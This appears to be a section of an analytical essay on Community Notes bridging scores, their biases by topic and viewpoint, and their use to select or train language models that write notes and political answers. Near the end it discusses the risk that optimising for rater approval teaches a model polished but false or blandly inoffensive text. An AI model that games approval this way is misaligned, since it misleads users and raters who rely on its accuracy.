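According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of notes. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025 and found that 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The share rated helpful varies by language. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, found that it was 5.83% for Polish notes and 24.26% for Serbian ones.

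A developer who treats every unpublished note as a bad example would therefore be wrong very often. Some unresolved notes are mediocre, and others divide the camps, as note A does. Note A would stay in "needs more ratings" even if ten times as many people rated it with the same split. Such a note may still be accurate, but Baxter and colleagues argue that it has limited use because it won't inform the people who reject it.

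Many other notes are waiting only because too few people have rated them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unresolved notes that met all the core model's main requirements except the score. For 178,783 of them, or 33.7%, $\bar r$ was already above 0.40, so more ratings of the same kind would eventually get them published. This probably overstates how many are good, since a note with few ratings can have a high average by luck. The number is still large compared with the 145,000 helpful notes that Selvam and colleagues counted.

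The missing ratings seldom arrive later. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third. Slashdot's moderators similarly tended to overlook late comments. The shortage may be getting worse on X. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) report in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

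Using the bridging score in place of the label doesn't fully solve this. A note with an $\bar r$ of 0.5 and five ratings scores 0.18, and so does a note with an $\bar r$ of 0.2 and 80 ratings. The first may be excellent, while the second has enough ratings to show that it is middling. A reward model trained on the scores alone would learn to treat the two notes as equally good. The developer could give notes with few ratings less weight, or leave them out.

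Published notes also arrive late. Laprevotte, citing Truong and colleagues, gives an average of 26 hours after the post, based on notes up to January 2025. Other estimates differ, partly because a few very slow notes raise the average. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that posts waited an average of 65.7 hours for their first helpful note, but the median was 15.3 hours. The median time between writing the note and a helpful rating was 6.2 hours, so much of the wait came before the note was written. The delay matters a great deal to readers of a false post, but a developer building a training set can wait for the locked label.

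### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to approve more of the waiting notes. Instead of requiring a fixed score, the precedent rule compares a note's ratings with those of notes that X has already judged. It first divides raters into two camps by the sign of their viewpoint factor. For each camp, it then measures how much support the note received beyond what those raters usually give, how much opposition it met, how many people rated it, and how many of them hold views far from the centre. Those four measures for two camps make eight in all. A note qualifies if it meets four conditions:

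- On all eight measures, its evidence is at least as strong as that of five or more notes that X published earlier.
- No note that X rated "not helpful" has evidence at least as strong as its own on all eight.
- Its total support reaches a minimum equal to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass if one more rater, from either camp, opposed it as strongly as the rule allows.

The rule compares only the ratings, so the earlier notes can be about any subject. It also avoids the oddity near the threshold, because an extra supportive rating can never disqualify a note as long as the estimates of the raters stay fixed.

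Laprevotte tested the rule retrospectively on 857,256 notes written between November 10, 2025 and the end of August 2026, using notes from before that period as precedents. X published 91,670 of the tested notes. The rule would have published 105,019, including 75.4% of those X published. When both approved a note, the rule approved it first 68.7% of the time. Its median lead was 0.9 hours, but its average lead was 9.3 hours because X took very long to approve some notes.

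To judge quality, Laprevotte used the ratings that X collects by showing notes to contributors at random, and kept those ratings out of the rule's calculations. These raters didn't seek out the notes, so they should be less partisan than the usual raters.

| Notes in the replay | Number | "Helpful" share among random raters |
|---|---|---|
| Published by X and by the rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published by X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
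| Added by the rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |
| Added by the rule if it waits for the lock | 22,351 | 91.0% |

The last row matters most for training data. More than a third of the notes that the rule added before their status locked no longer met its conditions at the lock. Waiting for the lock removes those notes, and the remaining additions are about as good as X's own published notes, which scored 90.8% overall. Including these additions would give a developer roughly 24% more positive examples than X's decisions alone.

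The rule isn't clearly the best way to find them. Laprevotte also rebuilt the Gaussian scorer with a lower threshold, so that it added about as many notes as the rule did. Random raters slightly preferred the notes that only the Gaussian version added. A replay can't show how publishing a note earlier would have changed its later ratings. The rule would also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get a note published.

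The quality measure is the plain share of "helpful" ratings, the same kind of average that put note A ahead of note B, so a note can do well by pleasing whichever camp has more contributors. Choosing raters at random reduces self-selection but doesn't prevent this. Splitting the random ratings by the raters' viewpoint factors would show whether both camps rate the added notes as highly as the ones X published.

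## What bridging scores reward in practice

Approval from both camps is useful to a developer only if it goes to the better notes. Suppose a post claims that a new bill gives every immigrant a free house. A note could win over both camps by linking to the bill and showing that it doesn't. A note could also win them over by saying that Congress is still debating the details, which nobody would dispute, but this wouldn't correct the claim. A longer note might explain what the bill does offer and why people support or oppose it.

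A high bridging score can therefore mean that a note is true, inoffensive, or fair to both sides. A political chatbot's answers should be true and fair, and an answer that is merely inoffensive is not much use. Most of the research so far concerns truth.

### Accuracy, sources and trust

Laprevotte cites an audit in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In an earlier comparison, notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Contributors don't seem to be simply repeating the fact-checkers. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that only 3.5% of nearly 1.9 million notes cited a fact-checking article.

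These results suggest that published notes are rarely wrong. They don't show that the bridging score ranks notes by accuracy, because that also depends on how accurate the unpublished notes are. If 95% of the unpublished vaccine notes are also accurate, the score mostly separates accurate notes that both camps like from other accurate notes. Truong and colleagues ran a simulation in which they set in advance which notes were helpful, and found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones.

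Raters also favour notes with good sources. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a finding by Solovev and Pröllochs that the odds of being judged helpful are 2.33 times as high for a note with an outside link. If half the notes without a link were judged helpful, about 70% of those with one would be. Notes that linked to highly biased sources were less likely to be judged helpful, whichever side the source was on. This pattern would appear if raters care about quality, but also if they just dislike the other side's sources.

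Almost every note has a link (96.2% of those with enough ratings to analyse), so the choice of source matters more than having one. In the United States, X published 21.3% of the notes that cited a professional fact-check, compared with 12% of all the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied. Among the notes citing fact-checks, X published 26.9% of those whose author the algorithm placed on the right and 17.6% of those whose author it placed on the left. Left-leaning contributors write most of the notes that cite fact-checkers, so a right-leaning author who cites one may be using a source that the other camp already trusts. Alternatively, right-leaning authors may cite fact-checkers only when the case is especially clear.

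Trust in notes seems to cross party lines. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of Community Notes data, attributes this to the open, collaborative process and the way notes explain what is wrong with a post. Laprevotte also mentions evidence that people trust notes more than bare warnings, largely because of the explanation. It is therefore hard to credit bridging for this trust, since a fact-checker who wrote an equally clear explanation might earn it too. A chatbot could copy the explanations, but someone reading its answer can't see that people from both camps approved it.

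Notes also change what people do. Laprevotte puts the reduction in resharing after a note appears at 45% to 62%, although about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. Authors may also delete the post in response. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the posts, 33.4% of those with a published note had disappeared, compared with 15.1% of those whose notes had not passed. Some of those authors would presumably have deleted a false post anyway.

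None of this compares the notes that bridging selects with accurate notes that it rejects. In the Twitter survey by Wojcik and colleagues, bridging chose more persuasive notes than a simple vote count did. That is closer to the comparison a developer needs, but the survey measured whether readers changed their minds about a tweet, and a persuasive note isn't necessarily a better one.

### Topics on which the camps rarely agree

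A bridging score depends on a text's subject as well as its quality. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) studied this with 70 million links shared on Facebook. A naive version of bridging, which ranked all the links together, could raise the quality of the websites near the top but also push down links about controversial topics.

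Both effects follow from rewarding approval across camps. Suppose 60% of the left and 40% of the right approve of an excellent article about abortion, while 70% of each side approve of a mediocre one about storm damage. Without penalties, the bridging score is the midpoint of the two approval rates, so the abortion article scores 0.5 and the storm article 0.7. The abortion article can score lower just because its subject divides people, even if nobody dislikes its reasoning.

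Community Notes shows the same pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten topics by keyword. The table gives seven of them, with the average distance of each topic's notes from the centre of the main left-right axis. A larger distance means the notes divide the camps more.

| Topic | Notes | Published | Average distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% | 0.27 |
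| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The topic counts are incomplete because the keywords are mostly English and left 79% of notes without a topic. Contributors wrote about 1.6 times as many notes on elections as on scams, but X published roughly 21,900 of the scam notes and 9,400 of the election notes. By these counts, a developer who kept only published notes would have more than twice as many examples about scams as about elections.

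Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap around four national elections. They compared notes about each election with all notes from the same country, from a month before the vote to a week after it. In the United States in 2024, X published 6.9% of election notes and 14.7% of notes overall. The figures were 8.2% and 10.9% in Britain, 12.8% and 16.8% in France, and 8.6% and 11.9% in Germany. X published election notes at a rate about a quarter lower than notes overall in the European countries and more than half lower in the United States.

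Election notes might be worse than other notes because people write them hurriedly and angrily. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't check each note's accuracy, so their figures can't rule this out. But some good notes clearly go unpublished. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that spread after the city's June 2026 primary. Posts said that an update of 24,000 ballots had contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative challenger. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct this, and X published none of them.

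DiResta blames raters who couldn't agree on verifiable facts. The number of notes may have added to the problem, because the same raters were spread across fifty notes and a note with few ratings can't score highly.

The shortage of high scores on divisive topics matters more for political training than for most other uses of bridging. A feed can show fewer posts about abortion and more about other topics, which some users may prefer, but a chatbot has to answer when someone asks about abortion. Pooled bridging data would contain the fewest good examples on divisive subjects, where they are already hardest to find.

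A reward model trained on the pooled scores could also learn to penalize the subject itself. Part of that error would cancel out, because training depends only on the difference in reward between answers to the same question, and every answer to a question about immigration mentions immigration. But an answer that shifts to visa scams, or stays so general that it barely touches the dispute, would still score too high relative to one that addresses the dispute.

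Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to take account of topic. One simple way to do that is to subtract the average score for the topic:

$$i_n^{\text{within}} = i_n - \bar{i}_{t},$$

where $i_n$ is the note's bridging score and $\bar{i}_t$ is the average for all notes on its topic $t$. If immigration notes average 0.10, an immigration note with a score of 0.30 gets 0.20. A scam note with a score of 0.45, on a topic that averages 0.40, gets only 0.05. A stricter version would compare only notes on the same post, which also gives a developer preference pairs with a shared prompt.

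The subtraction may discard a real difference in quality. Scam notes may be better on average, since it's easier to prove that a giveaway is fake than that a policy has failed. Broad topics also contain easy and hard parts, so the best-scoring notes on immigration might all be about misdated photographs of border crossings, with none on whether immigration lowers wages. Narrower topics would help, though each would have fewer notes. The best note on a divisive subject can still be one that a whole political camp rejects, so a developer should also keep the limit on the viewpoint factor.

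### A disagreement that left and right don't explain

Notes about Israel and Gaza have the lowest publication rate in the table, yet they divide left from right less than notes about immigration do. Something other than the left-right split may be keeping them unpublished.

The single viewpoint factor captures a real political divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they follow, then used the estimates to predict which camp would favour a note on each account's posts. The average AUROC across 13 countries was 0.81 (chance is 0.5), ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. So a note that both of the algorithm's camps favour usually has support across a political divide that matters in that country. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, the divide also reflects attitudes towards elites and institutions.

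Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint factor is enough. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, with two viewpoint factors for each rater and each note. To check that the second factor was real, they hid 2% of the ratings in a smaller release of the data and predicted them with different numbers of factors. On the 0-to-1 rating scale, the typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but a third factor reduced it only to 0.289. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two factors gave no improvement.

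In a harder test, Andreou and Sirivianos left out all notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, learned each rater's two positions from the other topics, and used those fixed positions to predict ratings on the two missing topics. The second position reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID-19 and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first position did. Raters who differ in their second position therefore seem to carry that disagreement from one topic to another.

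They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes on Ukraine and COVID-19 lie furthest out on it, while notes on immigration lie near the middle. This interpretation is plausible but unproven, because they didn't measure anyone's trust directly, and the test with the missing topics doesn't establish that its axis is the same one. The second axis may partly reflect region or language.

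A model with a single left-right axis can miss other divisions among raters. For example, raters might form four equal groups, according to whether they are on the left or right and whether they trust or distrust public institutions. Everyone who trusts institutions rates note C helpful, and nobody else does. Half of each group rates note D helpful. The left and the right each give both notes 50% approval, so without penalties a left-right model gives each note a bridging score of 0.5 and a viewpoint factor of 0. It can't distinguish a note supported by everyone who trusts institutions, on the left and the right, from one supported by half of every group, but a model with a second factor would.

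Andreou and Sirivianos looked for notes like C in the real data. They took the fifth of notes that least divided left from right, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and grouped them by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the group nearest the centre and 11.7% of the group furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes that divide people on the second axis get fewer ratings, which alone would keep many of them unpublished. Without the minimum, the share published fell from 45.8% in the nearest group to 2.7% in the furthest.

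Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful on their merits. The unpublished notes also had low bridging scores in the two-factor model, so adding a second axis under the present rule would not publish them. Note C likewise scores 0.5 with or without the second factor. The second factor records who supports a note, but X would still have to decide how to use that information. Requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement on either would be more permissive.

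The effect on a chatbot depends largely on whether the distrusted institution was right. Suppose a note answers a false claim about a vaccine by citing a national health agency, and raters who distrust the agency reject it. If the agency is correct, training on the score teaches the model to avoid sound official evidence whenever enough people distrust it. The same low score is a useful warning if the agency has made a mistake. Since the ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, a developer could pay experts to check only the notes that lie far out on the second axis, which would cost much less than checking every note.

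### Feeds that reward approval across parties

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested how bridging affects readers, which ratings of existing notes can't show. Their preregistered experiment with 1,500 people, reported in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, varied how an algorithm chose and ranked posts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), bridging helped to promote consensus. A different method, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking, led to more accurate judgments. An earlier version of the paper reported only partial support for its hypotheses, so the result needs repeating. Still, it is direct evidence that a ranking can be good at producing agreement without being the best for accuracy.

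*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test. For up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that showed each of them either the normal feed on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives. The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other's.

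The table shows the estimated changes compared with the normal feed. Polarisation is in standard deviations, and a negative number means less of it.

| Change to the feed | Polarisation | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|
| Move up posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| The same, and move down toxic posts | −0.042 | +0.48 |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 |
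| Replace political posts with ones both parties should like | −0.011 | −0.51 |
| Add news from reliable, balanced sources | −0.044 | +0.19 |

Only the −0.042 and −0.044 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. All five feeds together reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's feelings for the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. None of the five feeds significantly improved people's knowledge of the news.

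The fourth feed, which Stray and colleagues call Diverse Approval, is the most similar to Community Notes. It had the smallest effect on polarisation, but this doesn't prove it was worse than the others. The margin of error on its effect runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, which includes the results of the two successful feeds.

Diverse Approval also relied on estimated ratings instead of collecting them from people. Its designers asked GPT-4o-mini to score how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and accepted any post that scored at least 3 out of 5 for both. They didn't systematically check those scores against real people's ratings. A reward model for a chatbot would also have to predict approval from the text alone, so using its predictions without validation would carry the same risk.

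The drop in time on X, about a sixth of the average, might mean that posts with predicted appeal to both parties are duller. Replacing posts can't alone explain the drop, because the feed that challenged stereotypes also replaced political posts, and people who saw it spent longer on X.

The first two feeds in the table were also meant to reward nuance, but Stray and colleagues removed the nuance classifier after finding that it mostly measured comment length. A developer who trains a model to recognise fair political argument could easily make the same mistake.

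The evidence for reducing hostility is somewhat better than the evidence for rewarding approval from both sides. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a language model to rerank X feeds by how much partisan animosity the posts contained. Moving hostile posts down for ten days narrowed the gap in feelings by 2.1 points, according to Stray and colleagues. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week study on Bluesky, ranking by engagement amplified toxic political posts, and a simple redesign reduced this amplification without hurting users' overall experience. These experiments measured how feeds affect readers, and a post can calm readers without being true or fair.

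Bridging may also change what people write. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after Community Notes replaced majority voting with bridging. The estimated positions of both became less polarised. Contributors may have learned to write more fairly, or they may have moved to easier subjects. The comparison can't separate these effects from other changes at the time, and the positions are the algorithm's own estimates.

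### Separating true, inoffensive and fair

Published notes near the centre use words such as "scam", "giveaway" and "ethereum" far more often than published notes that lean to one side. Andreou and Sirivianos take this as a sign that whether a note wins over both sides depends mainly on its topic. They didn't test wording or tone, so bland notes may still do better than specific ones on the same subject.

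A developer could find out what bridging scores reward by collecting several notes on each of a few hundred political posts and labelling them in three ways. Fact-checkers would judge whether each note is accurate. Readers would say whether it makes a specific, checkable claim about what the post claims. The note about Congress still debating the housing bill would not meet that test. People on each side would say whether the note describes their position as they would. The developer could then see which labels predict the bridging score among notes on the same post. If vague notes score as well as equally accurate specific ones, the score is rewarding inoffensiveness.

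However, existing notes would be a poor test of fairness. Most correct one claim in 280 characters or fewer. That is enough to show that the housing bill gives nobody a free house, but it leaves little room to explain why some people support the bill and others oppose it. To learn whether cross-camp approval rewards that kind of explanation, a developer would need both camps to rate much longer answers.

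## Training a model on bridging scores

Once a developer has ratings from both camps, the next step is to train a reward model on them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with Community Notes ratings and using the reward model to improve the notes that language models write. It calls the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X. The proposal is about notes, which both people and language models would write, but only people would rate them and decide which ones appear.

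### Predicting the raters before the score

The method has four steps:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings how different kinds of rater respond to a note.
2. For each new note, it predicts the ratings that a varied set of people would give.
3. The Community Notes formula turns those predictions into an expected note intercept, the bridging score.
4. Reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward, so notes with high predicted scores become more likely.

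De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, had already built a version of the first three steps. They compute the score by least squares. Leaving out the penalties, this means choosing $i_n$ and $f_n$ to minimise

$$\sum_u \left(\hat r_{un} - \mu - i_u - i_n - f_u f_n\right)^2,$$

where $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating from rater $u$. The raters' own leniency and viewpoint are already known from their past ratings, so this is just fitting a straight line. Subtract $\mu$ and the rater's leniency from each rating, and plot what remains against the rater's viewpoint. The slope of the best line is the note's viewpoint factor, and its height at the centre is the bridging score.

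Training a reward model to predict individual ratings, then calculating the bridging score from them, has several advantages over predicting the score directly, although the direct method is simpler. Individual ratings provide far more training data. By October 2024, Community Notes had 78.8 million ratings and only 1.28 million notes, or about 62 ratings per note. Real bridging scores also depend on how many people rated a note, whereas a developer can give every new note the same number of simulated ratings. The predicted ratings also show which raters approve of a note, so a developer who later decides that a note must satisfy the less enthusiastic camp can change the formula without retraining the reward model.

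The developer also has to choose $\beta$, which sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose two possible notes have bridging scores of 0.32 and 0.24, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal model would write the higher-scoring note $e^{0.08/0.1}$, or about 2.2, times as often as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the ratio rises to about 3,000. The lower value would make sense only if the predicted scores were accurate enough to reliably distinguish notes this close together.

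As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run that uses a bridging score as the reward. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, but the feedback was citation counts. They built 720,341 pairs of scientific papers, matched by field and date, and trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper in each. Training raised one such judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. They then rewarded a second model for research ideas that the judge preferred. A model can evidently learn a community's judgments well enough to train another model. But a citation count, like a total of upvotes, doesn't measure whether the approval came from people who usually disagree.

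### How accurate the predictions are

In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) collected 104,966 posts with their notes and trained models to predict whether raters had found each note helpful. The best model for English reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1.

Predicting whether raters will find a note helpful is harder than the F1 score suggests. The dataset leaves out the great majority of notes because raters never reached a verdict on them. About two-thirds of the posts have only helpful notes, so if the F1 score is for the helpful class, a program that labeled every note helpful would score about 0.8. One of the most common complaints about unhelpful notes is that the post didn't need one, and a model can often predict that complaint from the post alone.

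Training needs a comparison between notes on the same post, but only 4,557 posts in the dataset, or 4.3%, have both a helpful and an unhelpful note, and 85% have a single note. The models were also much worse at predicting the reasons for a verdict, with F1 scores below 0.70, so a developer would have trouble using these predictions to penalise bias and missing evidence separately.

De and colleagues trained a neural network on 2.1 million ratings, giving it the text of the post, the text of the note, and each rater's leniency and viewpoint factor. The network can then simulate a jury of raters for any note. It draws each juror's rating at random from the predicted probabilities, because always choosing the most likely rating would produce too many "helpful" votes.

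When a post had two notes, the jury picked the one with the higher real score 76% of the time. It was right 73% of the time with three notes and 49% with four or more. These rates are much better than chance, but the jury still misordered about one pair in four. Random mistakes would mostly slow training down, but consistent ones are more dangerous because the model would learn to produce whatever the jury overrates.

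### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

Supernotes uses the jury to select notes, but doesn't train the model that writes them. When none of a post's existing notes has won approval, GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts that combine them. The jury scores the drafts, and filters remove any that contain biased language or speculation, exceed the character limit, or include links that weren't in the original notes. The highest-scoring draft that remains becomes the Supernote.

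De and colleagues then paid 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Supernotes also had a higher average bridging score, 0.32 against 0.24 for the existing notes. The choice of posts favoured the Supernotes, though, because the study used only posts for which the jury had already predicted that the Supernote would win and score above X's threshold of 0.40.

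A second experiment, with 20 participants, compared Supernotes with drafts picked at random from the same 100. The Supernote won 61.5% of the time, or odds of 1.6 to 1, compared with 75.2%, or 3.0 to 1, against the best existing note. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing 3.0 by 1.6 gives the odds that a random draft would beat the best existing note. These are 1.9 to 1, or a win rate of about 65%. By this estimate, more than half of the improvement (measured in log-odds) came from asking a language model to combine the notes, and the rest came from selecting among the drafts. The estimate is rough because the two experiments used different people and posts.

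The second experiment also doesn't show that bridging was responsible for the better selection, because De and colleagues didn't compare it with simply averaging the jury's predicted ratings. A jury that used the average might have chosen equally good drafts.

### What prompted models already achieve

Any trained model has to beat a well-prompted one, which is now hard to do. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes how a prompted system produced the first AI-written note to win approval on X. Perplexity searched the web, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the note and checked that the linked page supported it. Early versions produced too many poor notes, so the developer added more filters, including one for sarcastic or rhetorical posts.

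Li and Bakker ran a larger test between November 2025 and January 2026 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). Grok-4-fast gathered evidence and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes. Neither model was trained for the task. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The table shows the average share of ratings that were "helpful".

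| Raters | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The model's notes did better with every group, but their advantage on the right is not robust. When Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale in the centre and on the left, but only 0.01 on the right. In another version of their analysis, which lets the advantage vary continuously with viewpoint, it falls to zero at a factor of about +0.55 and is negative beyond that.

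When used as a reward, the bridging score can rise even if one camp likes the new note less. For a jury with equal numbers of raters at −0.6, 0 and +0.6, the fitted equation predicts that replacing a human note with the model's would change their ratings by about +0.09, +0.10 and −0.02 respectively. The bridging score would rise by about 0.06 despite the slight drop among raters on the right. A developer who wants both camps' ratings to rise would have to reward the lower of their two predicted ratings, or at least check it separately.

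The advantage also shrinks when the same people judge both notes. When raters had seen both a model's note and a human note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the model's note won 54.4% of the rest. X published a smaller share of the model's notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%), mostly because the model's notes arrived later and attracted fewer ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published about 28% of the model's and 27% of the human ones.

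R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers many more systems. It examined 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes on politics, X published 15.8% of those by AI and 5.7% of those by humans. AI notes needed 304 ratings for every published note, and human notes needed 908.

Note quality doesn't explain all of the threefold difference in ratings. AI notes received about 55 ratings each and human notes about 81, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of two comes from the higher publication rate, and the choice of posts may explain part of that. AI accounts can write only about posts for which enough users have requested a note, while people can write about any post. About 18% of the human notes also said that the post was not misleading, a verdict that AI accounts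 cannot submit. Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts better measures how well the notes themselves do, and it shows a much smaller advantage.

Most of the AI accounts are anonymous, so some of their operators may have trained their models. But the documented systems show that a developer can achieve a lot with search, instructions and filters. Training could still help a model decide whether to write a note. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, they said it was unnecessary 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street describes accurate notes that corrected jokes or checked details irrelevant to the post's point. Ratings record many such mistakes, so a model could learn from them when not to write a note. To be worthwhile, the training would have to work better than nathanpmyoung's sarcasm filter, which needed no ratings.

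### Persuasive errors and inoffensive prose

Li and colleagues warn that training for high scores could produce notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. Suppose raters catch 80% of clumsily written false notes but only 40% of polished ones. Training on their approval will then reward polish and make false notes harder to catch.

A reward model also adds errors of its own. The jury in Supernotes uses only the wording of the post and note and two numbers for each rater, without the contents of any linked pages. It will therefore give similar scores to a true note and a false one if their wording is similar.

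Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system attack a note while another defends it, with the rater deciding between them. This may well improve the ratings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for such debates as promising but still developing. But debates take time, and Community Notes is already short of ratings. Debates also wouldn't improve the reward model until it had learned from many ratings made with their help.

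Checking sources is more direct. Li and colleagues also suggest training models to verify sources as they write. A developer could go further and give no reward to any text whose links don't support it, using the kind of check in nathanpmyoung's system. This would stop many invented claims, but it would miss a note that quotes a real source selectively. Experts could look for such notes among the highest-scoring texts, where it would be easiest to spot a model that had learned to mislead raters.

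These checks matter more for a chatbot than for Community Notes, because people on X vote on each note before it appears, while a chatbot's answer reaches the user without a vote.

The other danger is what Li and colleagues call an "optimally inoffensive" style. Either camp can lower the score, so a model can often raise it by deleting whatever annoys one of them. An answer on rent control might lose its evidence about housing supply because the left dislikes it and its evidence about evictions because the right does, leaving only the statement that housing policy involves trade-offs.

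Li and colleagues propose adding a reward for novelty in style, framing or research. That might keep the notes from all sounding alike, but a note can be novel without having any substance. It would be better to reward substance, as Political Consistency Training does by multiplying its scores for balance and helpfulness. On the scales that Phan and colleagues use, a balanced and fully helpful answer scores 4 × 3 = 12, an equally helpful answer with a slight lean scores 2 × 3 = 6, and a balanced answer with nothing useful in it scores 4 × 0 = 0. A developer could multiply the bridging score by a similar grade for whether the text answers the question.

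So far, notes written by prompted models haven't been noticeably bland. R Street found that raters who liked an AI note said it addressed the claim directly 71.8% of the time, 6.4 percentage points more often than for human notes. This is reassuring about models before training, but it doesn't show how heavy optimisation for bridging scores would change them.

### Separating the raters from the formula

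Community feedback training differs from ordinary preference training in that it uses judgments from a community and combines them by bridging. Either difference could cause an improvement, so a fair test has to separate their effects.

| | Averages or totals | Bridging or another consensus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | Ordinary training on human preferences | The Habermas Machine and its 2022 predecessor |
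| Community | Training on Reddit votes or citations | Supernotes, for selection only; community feedback training, not yet tried |

Researchers had explored the top right cell before anyone proposed community feedback training. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) asked paid participants in Britain for their opinions on political questions. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a draft statement. The system wrote 16 drafts and chose the one with the best predicted agreement across the group. Participants preferred its statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time.

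They also compared ways of combining the predictions. Choosing the draft with the highest average predicted agreement worked about as well as choosing the one with the highest predicted agreement from its least satisfied person. This is the closest existing test of the formula alone, and it showed no clear benefit from protecting dissenters. It doesn't settle the question for bridging, because one unhappy person in a small group already pulls the average down a lot. But among thousands of raters split 80 to 20, a draft can have a high average even if the entire smaller camp dislikes it.

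*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested the Habermas Machine in a series of experiments with 5,734 participants. The system predicts how each member of a group would rank draft statements, then runs a simulated election to pick a winner. Members criticise the winner, and the system revises it. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system's statements presented the majority's position better than the mediators' did, but the two did not differ significantly in how they included the minority's position.

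Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. They also report that its fairly small reward model, fine-tuned on participants' rankings, predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time. Both findings support training on human judgments. But the participants were paid and recruited online, so a developer can get such judgments without a community.

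Later work has questioned whether the election is the best way to choose a statement. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), language models estimated how well each statement fitted the opinion it matched least. By this measure, a version of the Habermas Machine built on a small open model did worse than simple best-of-N selection, and giving the election more candidate statements brought no clear improvement. No people rated these statements, so the result is weak evidence of which ones a real group would accept.

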